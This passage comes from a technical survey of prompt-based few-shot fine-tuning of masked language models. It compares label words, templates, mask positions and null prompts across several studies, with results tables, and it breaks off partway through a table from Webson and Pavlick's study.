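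On MNLI, a prompt with first names as label words kept about 96% of the advantage over a new output layer, and the remaining difference is smaller than its margin of error. The advantage fell from 90 labelled examples to 12 on CB, and from 752 to 453 on BoolQ. On RTE, the model with first names did worse than the one with a new output layer, so the whole gain there comes from sensible label words.

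Le Scao and Rush attribute the contrast to the amount of data. With thousands of examples, the model can learn that a first name stands for "contradiction" and still benefit from the template, but a few dozen are too few for this. The explanation fits the results on MNLI and CB, but these datasets differ in more than size, and the results on RTE, which has about 2,500 examples, do not fall neatly between theirs.

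The MNLI result rules out the label words as the source of the advantage on that task. It does not show that the advantage comes from the template's wording, because the control also kept the mask and the pre-trained output layer.

### Sixteen examples per class on fifteen tasks

Gao and colleagues had made a similar comparison in December 2020, at one small training size but on more tasks. They trained RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class and used another 16 per class as a development set. PET's experiments had used one fixed training set, whereas Gao and colleagues drew five random samples for each task and averaged the results. For each sample, they chose the learning rate and batch size that did best on the development set.

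LM-BFF, short for "better few-shot fine-tuning of language models", adds labelled demonstrations and an automatic search for templates to prompt-based fine-tuning. The table shows results with handwritten prompts. Scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B (correlations, multiplied by 100) and MRPC and QQP (F1).

| Task | New output layer | Prompt | Prompt and demonstrations | New output layer, full data |
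|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 81.4 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 43.9 | 47.4 | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 76.9 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 90.8 |
| CR (product reviews) | 75.8 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| MPQA (short opinion phrases) | 72.0 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| TREC (kinds of question) | 88.8 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 97.4 |
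| CoLA (grammaticality) | 33.9 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 62.6 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 45.8 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 89.8 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 48.4 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 92.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 60.2 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 93.3 |
| RTE (entailment) | 54.4 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 80.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 76.6 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 91.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 60.7 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 81.7 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 53.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 91.9 |

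Gao and colleagues report that their full method, with searched templates and demonstrations, beats head-based fine-tuning by 11 points on average and by about 30 on SNLI. A single handwritten prompt gains 7.6 points on average over the 15 tasks, and demonstrations add another 2.5. Without CoLA, the handwritten prompt gains 9.9 points on average.

Prompts helped most on SNLI, MNLI and STS-B, where they raised scores by 17 to 29 points. They raised scores by 10 to 15 points on most sentiment tasks, made almost no difference on Subj, and lowered scores on TREC, MRPC and CoLA. The drop on MRPC is smaller than the variation between samples, but the drop on CoLA is 25 points.

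On SNLI, LM-BFF's accuracy lead disappeared at around 256 examples per class, or 768 in all. This can be consistent with an average advantage of 3,500 examples on MNLI, a similar task, because that figure measures the advantage in training examples rather than accuracy. Once the accuracy curves are nearly flat, a difference too small to see on a plot can still correspond to thousands of examples.

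### Adding demonstrations during fine-tuning

In-context learning hardly helped RoBERTa-large when Gao and colleagues gave it 32 random examples. Compared with using no examples, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8% on SST-2 and fell from 49.5% to 47.1% on SNLI.

LM-BFF instead puts demonstrations into the input while training the model. At each step, it draws one example of each class and adds these examples, with their blanks filled in, after the text to classify. At test time, it averages the predictions over 16 sets of demonstrations.

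Adding randomly chosen demonstrations raised accuracy on SNLI from 77.2% to 78.8% but lowered F1 on MRPC from 74.5 to 70.9. Gao and colleagues therefore drew only from the half of each class most similar to the text being classified, which raised accuracy on SNLI to 79.7% and F1 on MRPC to 77.8. They measured similarity with SBERT, a sentence-comparison model trained on SNLI and MNLI, which gave the method indirect access to many more labels on the entailment tasks. Measuring similarity with plain RoBERTa worked almost as well on SNLI (79.5%) and MRPC (76.6) but lowered accuracy on TREC from 84.8% with no demonstrations to 83.4%.

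Demonstrations helped least on tasks where the prompt had already brought the model close to its full-data score. On SST-2, MR and CR, they changed nothing, while on QNLI and QQP they added more than four points. They also doubled the low score on CoLA.

### Why the format might help

For a two-class task, standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer of $2 \times 1{,}024 = 2{,}048$ random weights to RoBERTa-large, while prompting adds none. Gao and colleagues suggest that prompts help partly because so many weights are hard to learn from 32 examples.

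Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa and trained only the new output layer, then fine-tuned the whole model starting from that trained layer instead of from random numbers. The table compares this method with prompt-based fine-tuning, using stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule, throughout.

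| Examples per class | Method | SST-2 | TREC | MNLI | SNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | New output layer, trained first | 79.7 | 62.7 | 35.2 | 41.3 | 50.2 |
| 16 | Prompt | 89.0 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 60.0 |
| 64 | New output layer, trained first | 85.6 | 86.8 | 50.0 | 61.9 | 53.6 |
| 64 | Prompt | 89.7 | 93.2 | 68.7 | 77.3 | 68.9 |
| 512 | New output layer, trained first | 91.4 | 97.2 | 77.8 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
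| 512 | Prompt | 92.0 | 97.2 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 76.3 |

Without the random start, the gap was still 24 points on MNLI and SNLI with 16 examples per class, so random initialization is not the whole problem. But the output layer had been trained on the same few examples and had no other information about the classes, so an output layer with more information might still do better.

Gao and colleagues' other explanation for the gain from prompts is that fine-tuning with a prompt continues the word prediction of pre-training. If this is right, the gain should depend on how good the model's pre-training was. By contrast, if only the number of new weights mattered, two models with equally large output layers should gain about equally.

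The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both need 3,072 new weights for three classes, but on SNLI the prompt helped RoBERTa much more. It raised BERT's accuracy from 51.4% to 59.2% and RoBERTa's from 48.4% to 77.2%. The size of the output layer cannot explain this difference, though the two models also differ in their vocabulary, training text and length of pre-training. On MRPC, the prompt lowered BERT's F1 from 74.4 to 66.8.

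A prompt can make a task easier to learn even when the model cannot do it beforehand. On RTE and STS-B, RoBERTa's untrained prompt did no better than guessing, but prompt-based fine-tuning beat a new output layer by 15 and 17 points. These results count against a simple version of the resemblance argument, in which the model can already do the task and the prompt only brings the answer out. CoLA does support that version, because the untrained prompt scored 2.0, about the same as guessing, and fine-tuning through the prompt gained little.

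**Small changes to the weights.** Malladi and colleagues ask why training more than 100 million weights on a few dozen examples does not simply memorise them. Their answer uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similar two texts look to the training process. For each text $x$, the gradient records how the model's output $f(x)$ would change if each weight $\theta_j$ moved slightly from its starting value. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their gradients:

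$$K(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j} \cdot \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_j}$$

If fine-tuning moves the weights so little that these gradients stay about the same, one training step on the text $x_t$ changes the output for any other text $x$ by

$$f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x) \approx -\eta\, \chi_t\, K(x, x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi_t$ measures how wrong the model was on $x_t$. Suppose the score for "great" was too low on a positive training review, so that $\chi_t = -0.5$, and the learning rate is 0.1. A new review with a similarity of 4 to the training review then gains 0.2 on its score for "great", and a review with a similarity of 0 is unaffected. Fine-tuning under these conditions amounts to classifying each new text by its weighted similarity to the training examples. It has about as much freedom as there are examples, however many weights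 the model has.

Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning behaves this way in an idealised, infinitely wide network if the pre-trained model can already solve the task through the prompt. The model's errors are then small, so small corrections are enough. A model with a random output layer cannot meet this condition, because its initial predictions are wrong however good the pre-trained layers are.

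Malladi and colleagues tested 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Fine-tuning consistently behaved like a kernel method on eight of them, by thresholds the researchers set by hand. With a prompt, the kernel classifier often came close to actual fine-tuning. On some tasks where the two were within 3 points with a prompt, the kernel classifier fell up to 16 points short with a new output layer instead.

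The kernel account fits worst on the tasks where prompts help most. Fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI did not show kernel behaviour, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to an awkward template, since "Maybe" between two sentences is often ungrammatical. Yet the prompt's lead over a new output layer was far larger on those tasks than on SST-2, where the account works well. With a null prompt on SST-2, the kernel's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, but fine-tuning still reached about 88%. So small, predictable weight changes may accompany a good prompt, but they are not necessary for the gain.

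Researchers still use the kernel approach. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) builds on the same theory and tests how closely the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 follows it. The paper also describes newer work that makes the approximation more accurate by penalising large weight changes.

**Less irrelevant information.** In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) analyse frozen models mathematically. They assume that hidden states generate the words of a text and that the correct label depends on those states. A classifier that sees only the model's word probabilities has to infer the states from those probabilities.

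Suppose the vocabulary has two words. State A produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, state B with 0.1 and 0.9, and state C with 0.5 and 0.5. Word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 could mean state C or an even mixture of A and B, so no classifier can always recover the state from them. If the label depends only on A and B, and a prompt makes the model give C zero probability, the ambiguity disappears.

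Wei and colleagues prove that a linear output layer can recover the label if no state's word probabilities are a combination of the others'. That is impossible when there are more states than words, as one would expect in real language. With a learned prompt, the condition has to hold only for the states that matter to the task. In their experiments on synthetic text, prompts worked under this relaxed condition, while output layers alone did poorly. The prompt in this theory is a learned vector rather than a phrase, and it is used with a new output layer. The theory therefore supports conditioning the model on the task, but not the claim that ordinary language is the best way to do it.

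### More labels and newer models

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* repeated the comparison on RoBERTa-large in November 2026, on 11 classification datasets at much larger training sizes as well.

| Training labels | New output layer | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.82 | 91.91 | 4.09 |
| 128 | 90.69 | 92.84 | 2.15 |
| 512 | 93.22 | 93.85 | 0.63 |
| 8,192 | 94.65 | 95.08 | 0.43 |

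If we interpolate linearly between its average scores at 128 and 512 labels, a new output layer needs about 310 labels to match the prompt's score with 64. The prompt is therefore worth roughly 250 examples at that point, similar to what Le Scao and Rush found on several tasks. Both methods used a development set of up to 1,024 labelled examples, far more than the smaller training sets contained.

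The untrained label words, after a correction for their bias, scored 87.25% in the 64-label setting, nearly as much as a new output layer trained on all 64 examples. For some datasets the prompts had been tuned on the development set, which inflates that figure, but it suggests that much of the prompt's value on these mostly sentiment and topic tasks exists before training. On CoLA, the untrained label words scored 45.1%, well below the 69.1% from always choosing the more common class. With 16 examples per class, prompt-based fine-tuning reached only 57.8% on CoLA, compared with 69.9% for a new output layer, so the prompt gave the model a worse starting point there.

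Prompts also made training more reliable. Across 264 runs of each method with 512 to 8,192 labels, four head-based runs and 20 LoRA runs collapsed to roughly predicting the most common class, but no prompt-based runs did.

With left-to-right models and plentiful labels, the advantage of prompts can reverse. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice benchmarks with about 1,100 to 40,000 training examples. One version learned to produce the letter of the correct answer, and the other used a new layer to score each candidate answer separately. The new layer was 2 to 3 points better in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the difference was not significant in models above 3 billion. A letter such as "B" has no meaning related to the answer, so this format lacks one benefit that prompts offer when labels are scarce. The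 new layer also had only 1,024 weights in the smallest model, which thousands of examples can easily train.

Producing a label as text can also fail in ways that a new output layer cannot. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to write its answer as a letter, a full class name or a structured list. On one dataset, F1 ranged from 0.753 with letters to 0.850 with lists. On another, it was 0.262 with letters, 0.277 with names and 0.838 with lists. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap of more than 0.5 on the second dataset is unlikely to be chance.

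## Which parts of the prompt carry the gain

Replacing a new output layer with a prompt changes several things at once. The input gains a template and a mask at a particular position, and the classes gain label words whose weights are already trained. Changing or removing one of these parts while keeping the others fixed can test the second premise, that the template's wording matters.

### Small changes to two prompts

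Gao and colleagues ran such a test on SST-2 and SNLI before their main experiments, with RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class. The table gives average accuracy over five samples, with the standard deviation in brackets. The SNLI label words stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order.

| Task | Prompt | Label words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | review It was ___. | great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) |
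| SST-2 | review It was ___. | good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) |
| SST-2 | review It was ___. | cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) |
| SST-2 | review It was ___. | dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) |
| SST-2 | review It was ___. | terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) |
| SST-2 | New output layer | none | 81.4 (3.8) |
| SNLI | sentence 1? ___, sentence 2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 77.2 (3.7) |
| SNLI | sentence 1. ___, sentence 2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 76.2 (3.3) |
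| SNLI | sentence 1? ___ sentence 2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 74.9 (3.0) |
| SNLI | sentence 1 sentence 2 ___ | Yes / Maybe / No | 65.8 (2.4) |
| SNLI | sentence 2? ___, sentence 1 | Yes / Maybe / No | 62.9 (4.1) |
| SNLI | sentence 1? ___, sentence 2 | Maybe / No / Yes | 60.6 (4.8) |
| SNLI | New output layer | none | 48.4 (4.8) |

On SST-2, using "cat" as the label word for positive reviews and "dog" for negative ones kept 10 of the 11 points of accuracy that the prompt gained over a new output layer. Swapping the two words lowered accuracy by another five points, and Gao and colleagues do not know why RoBERTa associates "cat" more strongly with positive reviews. Using "terrible" for positive reviews and "great" for negative ones lost nearly the whole gain.

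This is probably because of where training starts. Swapping the label words raises the loss on the pizza review from 0.08 to 2.58, while two words that the model finds equally likely give a loss of about 0.69. With swapped words, training on a few dozen examples must first undo what the model learned in pre-training.

On SNLI, changing the punctuation lowered accuracy by one to two points, and moving the mask to the end lowered it by 11. That version also dropped the question mark and the comma, but their effect is probably too small to explain the loss. Putting the hypothesis before the premise lowered accuracy by 14 points, although this order can read more naturally to a person, as in "Someone is making music? Yes, a man is playing a guitar." PET's entailment templates used this order, and Gao and colleagues got better results when they put the premise first.

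Every variant still beat the new output layer, even the SNLI prompt in which "Yes" meant contradiction. But the pilot covered only two tasks, and every variant that removed the template's words also moved the mask.

### Removing the words

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, removed the parts more systematically. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight datasets with six kinds of prompt:

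- handwritten prompts based on earlier work, including PET
- prompts that they wrote from intuition, one per task, and never revised
- the earlier prompts with random vectors in place of the template words, trained together with the model
- null prompts, which contain only the input and the mask but keep the earlier label words
- null verbalizers, which keep the earlier template but use random label words
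- null prompts with random label words

They drew 32 examples per class and chose the training settings by four-fold cross-validation, testing on each quarter of the examples in turn after training on the other three. They then trained on 16 examples per class and used the other 16 to decide when to stop. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random samples.

To compare methods, they counted the datasets that each one won. For every pair of methods on a dataset, Welch's t-test checks whether the gap between the average scores $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ is large relative to the variation between the $n$ samples:

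$$t = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{b}}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n + s_b^2/n}}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations. If two methods average 66 and 62 over ten samples, with standard deviations of 3 and 5, then $t = 4/\sqrt{0.9 + 2.5}$, or 2.17, which just passes the usual 5% threshold. The winner on each dataset is the method that significantly beats the most others, and tied methods all count as winners.

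The handwritten prompts from earlier work did best on average for both models, though Logan and colleagues suspect that some had been tuned on large validation sets. The prompts written from intuition were noticeably worse, and with RoBERTa, null prompts won on more datasets than the intuitive prompts did. But the intuitive entailment prompts ended with "Label: ___", while the null prompts kept the mask between the two sentences. The null prompts may therefore have won because of the mask's position, not because the words in the intuitive prompts hurt performance.

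The null prompt with random label words involves no human design except the order of its parts. It still significantly outperformed a new output layer on three datasets with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT, so some of the gain must come from predicting at a mask with the pre-trained output layer. Le Scao and Rush had found a similar result on MNLI with first names as label words.

Win counts don't show how much a method loses by, so the table gives F1 for CB, MRPC and QQP and accuracy for the other tasks. The "Prompt" columns contain the results for the earlier handwritten prompts.

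| Task | RoBERTa, new output layer | RoBERTa, prompt | RoBERTa, null prompt | ALBERT, new output layer | ALBERT, prompt | ALBERT, null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.0 | 63.9 | 59.9 | 53.3 | 73.5 | 53.7 |
| CB | 74.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 56.5 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| MNLI | 39.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| MRPC | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| QNLI | 58.2 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 67.3 |
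| QQP | 61.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| RTE | 54.5 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| SST-2 | 72.9 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 62.9 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| Average | 61.3 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 58.1 | 74.2 | 70.0 |

On average, the null prompt keeps 79% of the prompt's gain with RoBERTa and 74% with ALBERT, but results on single tasks differ greatly from these averages. Without the template, ALBERT fell from 73.5% to 53.7% on BoolQ and RoBERTa from 68.8% to 54.6% on RTE, in both cases to the level of a new output layer. On QNLI, however, RoBERTa scored eight points higher without the template.

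Le Scao and Rush compared handwritten prompts for the same task and found that random seeds usually made more difference than the choice of prompt. The exception was again BoolQ, where one prompt had a clear advantage when there were few training examples.

### The position of the mask

Even a null prompt needs a position for the mask. Mao, Middleton and Niranjan (2023), in *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?*, kept the words of one template per task and moved them around the input. With a single sentence, the mask can go before or after it, and template words can fill any of the three gaps before, between and after the sentence and the mask. At least one gap must be filled, so there are 2 × (2³ − 1) = 14 arrangements. Two sentences in a fixed order allow three places for the mask and leave four gaps, so there are 3 × (2⁴ − 1) = 45.

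RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on five samples per setting. The table shows the gap between the best and worst arrangements, and then the accuracy of null prompts with 16 examples per class.

| Task | Gap, 16 per class | Gap, 128 per class | Null prompt, mask first | Mask between sentences | Mask last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 82.8 | – | 89.4 |
| CR | 3.3 | 1.2 | 89.0 | – | 90.7 |
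| TREC | 3.3 | 1.1 | 83.6 | – | 86.0 |
| RTE | 17.8 | 18.1 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| BoolQ | 14.8 | 13.3 | 59.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

The arrangement matters little for single sentences, and even less with more data. For sentence pairs, the gap between the best and worst arrangements is large, and eight times as much data barely reduces it. Part of this gap is due to chance, because the best and worst of 45 noisy averages will differ even if all the arrangements are equally good. If the averages had independent errors of about two points each, the gap would be around nine points. The gaps on RTE are well above that, at 18 to 23 points across the four training sizes.

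The best arrangement was often ungrammatical. On BoolQ with 32 examples per class, the best one put the passage first, then "Question: ? Answer: .", then the mask and finally the question. It beat PET's grammatical template by 3.8 points. No position was best on every task, so a good position for entailment may not suit yes-or-no questions. Finding a good one doesn't have to take many labels, though. When Logan and colleagues tried the different orders of a null prompt on MNLI, accuracy on the small development set explained 79% of the variation in test accuracy.

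### Sentences, keywords and bare masks

If the template helps because it resembles pre-training text, a fluent sentence should work better than a keyword label. *Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?* (2022) compares the two using RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class. For film reviews, the fluent template is "It was ___." and the keyword template is "Sentiment: ___."

| Task | New output layer | Fluent template | Keywords | Null prompt |
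|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| SST-5 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| MR | 76.9 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| CR | 75.8 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| MPQA | 72.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 80.6 |
| Subj | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| TREC | 88.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| CoLA | 33.9 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Keywords beat fluent templates on all eight tasks, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, so fluency brought no benefit. Keywords also beat null prompts on every task except CoLA, and the paper concludes that a prompt should contain a hint about the task. However, most of the differences are no larger than the variation between samples, and the only sizeable one is the 4.6-point gap on MPQA. With the full training sets, keywords and null prompts each did better on four tasks.

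Keywords had a clearer advantage in finding names in text, a structured task that a prompt with a single blank cannot handle. The method instead scores a separate statement about each stretch of text, such as "London is a location entity" or, in keyword form, "London: location entity". With few examples, F1 was 34.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, 62.1 for sentence prompts and 70.0 for keyword prompts. With full data, all three scored between 90 and 91.

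Three research groups have measured the same null prompt on SST-2, with the same model and 16 training examples per class. Logan and colleagues got 83.8%, Mao and colleagues 89.4% and the 2022 comparison 92.7%. Their scores with the template "It was ___." were much closer together, between 90.8% and 92.6%. On RTE, the null prompt with the mask in the middle scored 54.6% in Logan and colleagues' main experiment but 65.5% in Mao and colleagues'. The large losses from dropping the template thus depend partly on the training settings. A few words of template seem to make the result less sensitive to those settings, which is useful when there are too few labels to tune them.

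### Label words chosen by a program

Choosing label words by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model's vocabulary. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, tried to replace that knowledge with a search called PETAL. Checking every combination of words is impossible, so the search treats each class separately. Let $q(t \mid x)$ be the probability that the untrained model gives the word $t$ at the mask for the input $x$. For a class $y$ with $n_y$ of the $n$ examples, PETAL in effect looks for the words with the largest value of

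$$\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{x \in y} \ln q(t \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n - n_y}\sum_{x \notin y} \ln q(t \mid x)$$

Suppose "the" has a probability of 2% after every question in Yahoo Questions. Its two averages are equal, so it scores zero. If "physics" has a probability of 0.1% after science questions and 0.001% after others, it scores $\ln 100$, about 4.6. Without the subtraction, the search chose words that are likely everywhere, such as "the", "Your" and "reader". With it, the search found "scientists" and "Physics" for science. On MNLI, it found "but" and "yet" for contradiction, though only words like "she" and "god" for neutral.

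The table shows accuracy with 50 labelled examples in total, using RoBERTa-large and PET's full procedure. The automatic and random versions use ten words per class and average the words' scores.

| Label words | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo Questions | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (new output layer) | 44.8 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Random | 49.3 | 83.4 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
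| PETAL | 55.9 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Handwritten | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

With random label words, PET was only one point better than a new output layer, even though it also had unlabelled text to learn from. On Yahoo Questions it was worse. This is compatible with the "cat" and "dog" result, because SST-2 has two classes with 16 examples each, while Yahoo Questions has ten classes with five each. The model has to learn what each arbitrary word stands for, which is harder with more classes and fewer examples.

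Gao and colleagues shortlisted label words to which the pretrained model gave a high probability for each class. They kept the combinations that classified the training examples best, fine-tuned a model with each, and chose the combination that scored best on the development set. Accuracy was lower than with handwritten label words on SST-2 (91.5% against 92.7%) and SNLI (75.6% against 77.2%), but higher on TREC (87.0% against 84.8%), where the classes are awkward to name. Many of the words looked reasonable, such as "irresistible" and "pathetic" for film reviews, but the top candidates for SNLI included "Hi" for entailment, "Watch" for neutral and "Worse" for contradiction.

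The 2022 comparison used the same search and got its best results on five of eight tasks by combining searched label words with keyword templates. Its winning pairs included "pure" and "dead" for positive and negative reviews. It also tested new label tokens that start with random vectors. These are in effect a new output layer applied to the network's vector at the mask instead of the classification token. Leaving out CoLA, keyword prompts averaged 83.8 with ordinary label words and 80.5 with the new tokens, compared with 75.7 for an ordinary new output layer. Keyword prompts therefore kept roughly three fifths of their gain without pretrained label words, though on MPQA the new tokens did worse than the ordinary output layer.

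Later work starts from the handwritten label word instead of replacing it. In *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023) place "and" next to the label word so that the model suggests related words. They report significantly better results than existing methods on five datasets in five languages.

### Training only the bias terms

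Prompt-based fine-tuning normally produces a full copy of the model for every task. Logan and colleagues asked how many weights need to change. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that most layers add after multiplying their input by a matrix. These make up about 0.1% of the weights, so many tasks can share one model, with a small file for each.

| Model | Prompt | All weights | Bias terms only |
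|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Handwritten | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa | Null | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| ALBERT | Handwritten | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| ALBERT | Null | 70.0 | 65.4 |

Averaged over the same eight datasets, training only the bias terms with a handwritten prompt worked as well as training all the parameters. Training only the roughly one thousand output weights of the label words, or about ten numbers that rescale their scores, lowered average accuracy a lot. Training only the prompt, with the model frozen, also did much worse, by as much as 40 points on CB.

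Logan and colleagues recommend combining null prompts with bias-only training, which their results support for RoBERTa but not for ALBERT. With RoBERTa, the combination even recovered the loss on RTE and scored 65.4%. With ALBERT, it scored nine points below bias-only training with a handwritten prompt and fell to 52.8% on BoolQ.

### Weighing the components

For masked models with a few hundred million weights and about 16 examples per class, the template's words account for roughly two to four points on average across Logan and colleagues' datasets, and less on the single-sentence tasks of the 2022 comparison. The mask's position and the order of the inputs account for more on entailment, typically ten points or more. Arbitrary label words do little harm when there are two classes and enough examples to learn them, but they can remove most of the gain when there are many classes or when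 their ordinary meaning contradicts the labels. The second premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Wording affects the result, occasionally by a lot, but on most tasks most of the gain does not depend on it.

### Effects on tasks outside the training set

All of these experiments tested a model on the task it was trained for. Newer work on larger left-to-right models confirms that wording matters little in that setting. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to classify film reviews with one prompt and tested with others, including a question-and-answer format and one with "good" and "bad" as the answers. Accuracy stayed high with every prompt, although the same changes had affected it before fine-tuning.

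The wording of a training prompt can still affect the model's performance on other tasks. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one task and then on another. For the later task, they used either the original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested each of the 21 resulting models on the task just learned, the earlier task and unseen tasks.

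Models trained with different wordings of an instruction scored almost the same on the task they had just learned, but very differently on other tasks. In one sequence, the later task was to summarise product reviews. Training Llama 2 with the instruction "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" gave scores 65% lower on the earlier task and 55% lower on an unseen task than training with the original instruction. The more awkward "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" gave scores 91% and 52% higher than the original.

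These percentages are relative, so they look large where the original score was low. Across 120 sequences of tasks, prompts that protected the earlier task also tended to help on unseen ones, with correlations often as high as 0.6, which random variation between runs would not produce. The better prompts could also be recognised before training, because the model already had a lower loss on the task's examples with those prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest that such a prompt draws on abilities the model already has, so training needs to change less. Consistent with this, the weight updates from these prompts conflicted less with those for other tasks.

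They turned this into a method that writes 20 paraphrases, measures the loss for each on a sample of the training data and trains with the one that has the lowest loss. Average performance at the end of a sequence of tasks rose in all 48 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss lowered performance. These models trained on at least 1,000 examples per task, so the results do not show how large the effect is with a few dozen.

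Sensitivity to wording on new tasks is also hard to remove by training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks, with every available template. With every training method they tried, the gap between the best and the worst template stayed at 40% to 57% of performance. Training on many templates helped the smaller models most. When trained with a single template per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 on the worst test template, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. Training on mixed templates, with only one template in each batch, raised this to 0.363.

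Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well. Different wordings of the same example pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in opposite directions, so part of each update cancelled out.

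## Whether models understand the template as an instruction

The third premise is that wording matters because the model understands it. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, derived a testable prediction from how people learn. Someone who sees pairs of sentences, answers 0 or 1 each time and gets a reward for correct answers would need many trials to work out what earns the reward. If the experimenter instead asks whether the first sentence makes the second one true, they can answer well from the start. Head-based fine-tuning resembles learning by trial and error, and a prompt seems to resemble the direct question.

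If prompts help because models understand them as instructions, a model should learn faster from a proper instruction than from a question about something else, an unrelated remark or no instruction at all. Webson and Pavlick wrote templates of each kind and measured how fast models learned with them.

### Five kinds of template

The main task was RTE, where the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

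| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | premise Are we justified in saying that "hypothesis"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | premise Can that be paraphrased as: "hypothesis"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | premise Is this a sports news? hypothesis |
| Irrelevant | 5 | premise Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "hypothesis"? |
| Null | 2 (6 for masked models) | premise hypothesis |

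The moderately misleading questions are close to entailment but usually have different answers. One of the two researchers checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that correctly answered the paraphrase question would match about 14 of the 30 entailment labels, no better than guessing.

To isolate the effect of the template's meaning, Webson and Pavlick used "yes" and "no" as the label words in their main experiment. They put the premise before the hypothesis and left the blank for the end, except in some null prompts. They wrote all the main templates before testing them. They trained models on 4 to 256 examples, repeated this with four different draws of examples, and used the same examples for every template within a draw. They did not use PET's unlabelled text or groups of models. A separate experiment combined the templates with 13 pairs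 of label words, for a total of more than 390 prompts.

The smallest model was ALBERT, with 235 million parameters by their count. They also trained T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters and several versions of T0, a T5 model that its developers had trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, received 16 examples in its input instead of being trained on them. For each trained model, they chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on the same validation data, which probably inflates every score somewhat.

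### What the models learned from each kind

The table shows median accuracy on RTE.

| Model | Examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T5, 3 billion | 32 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
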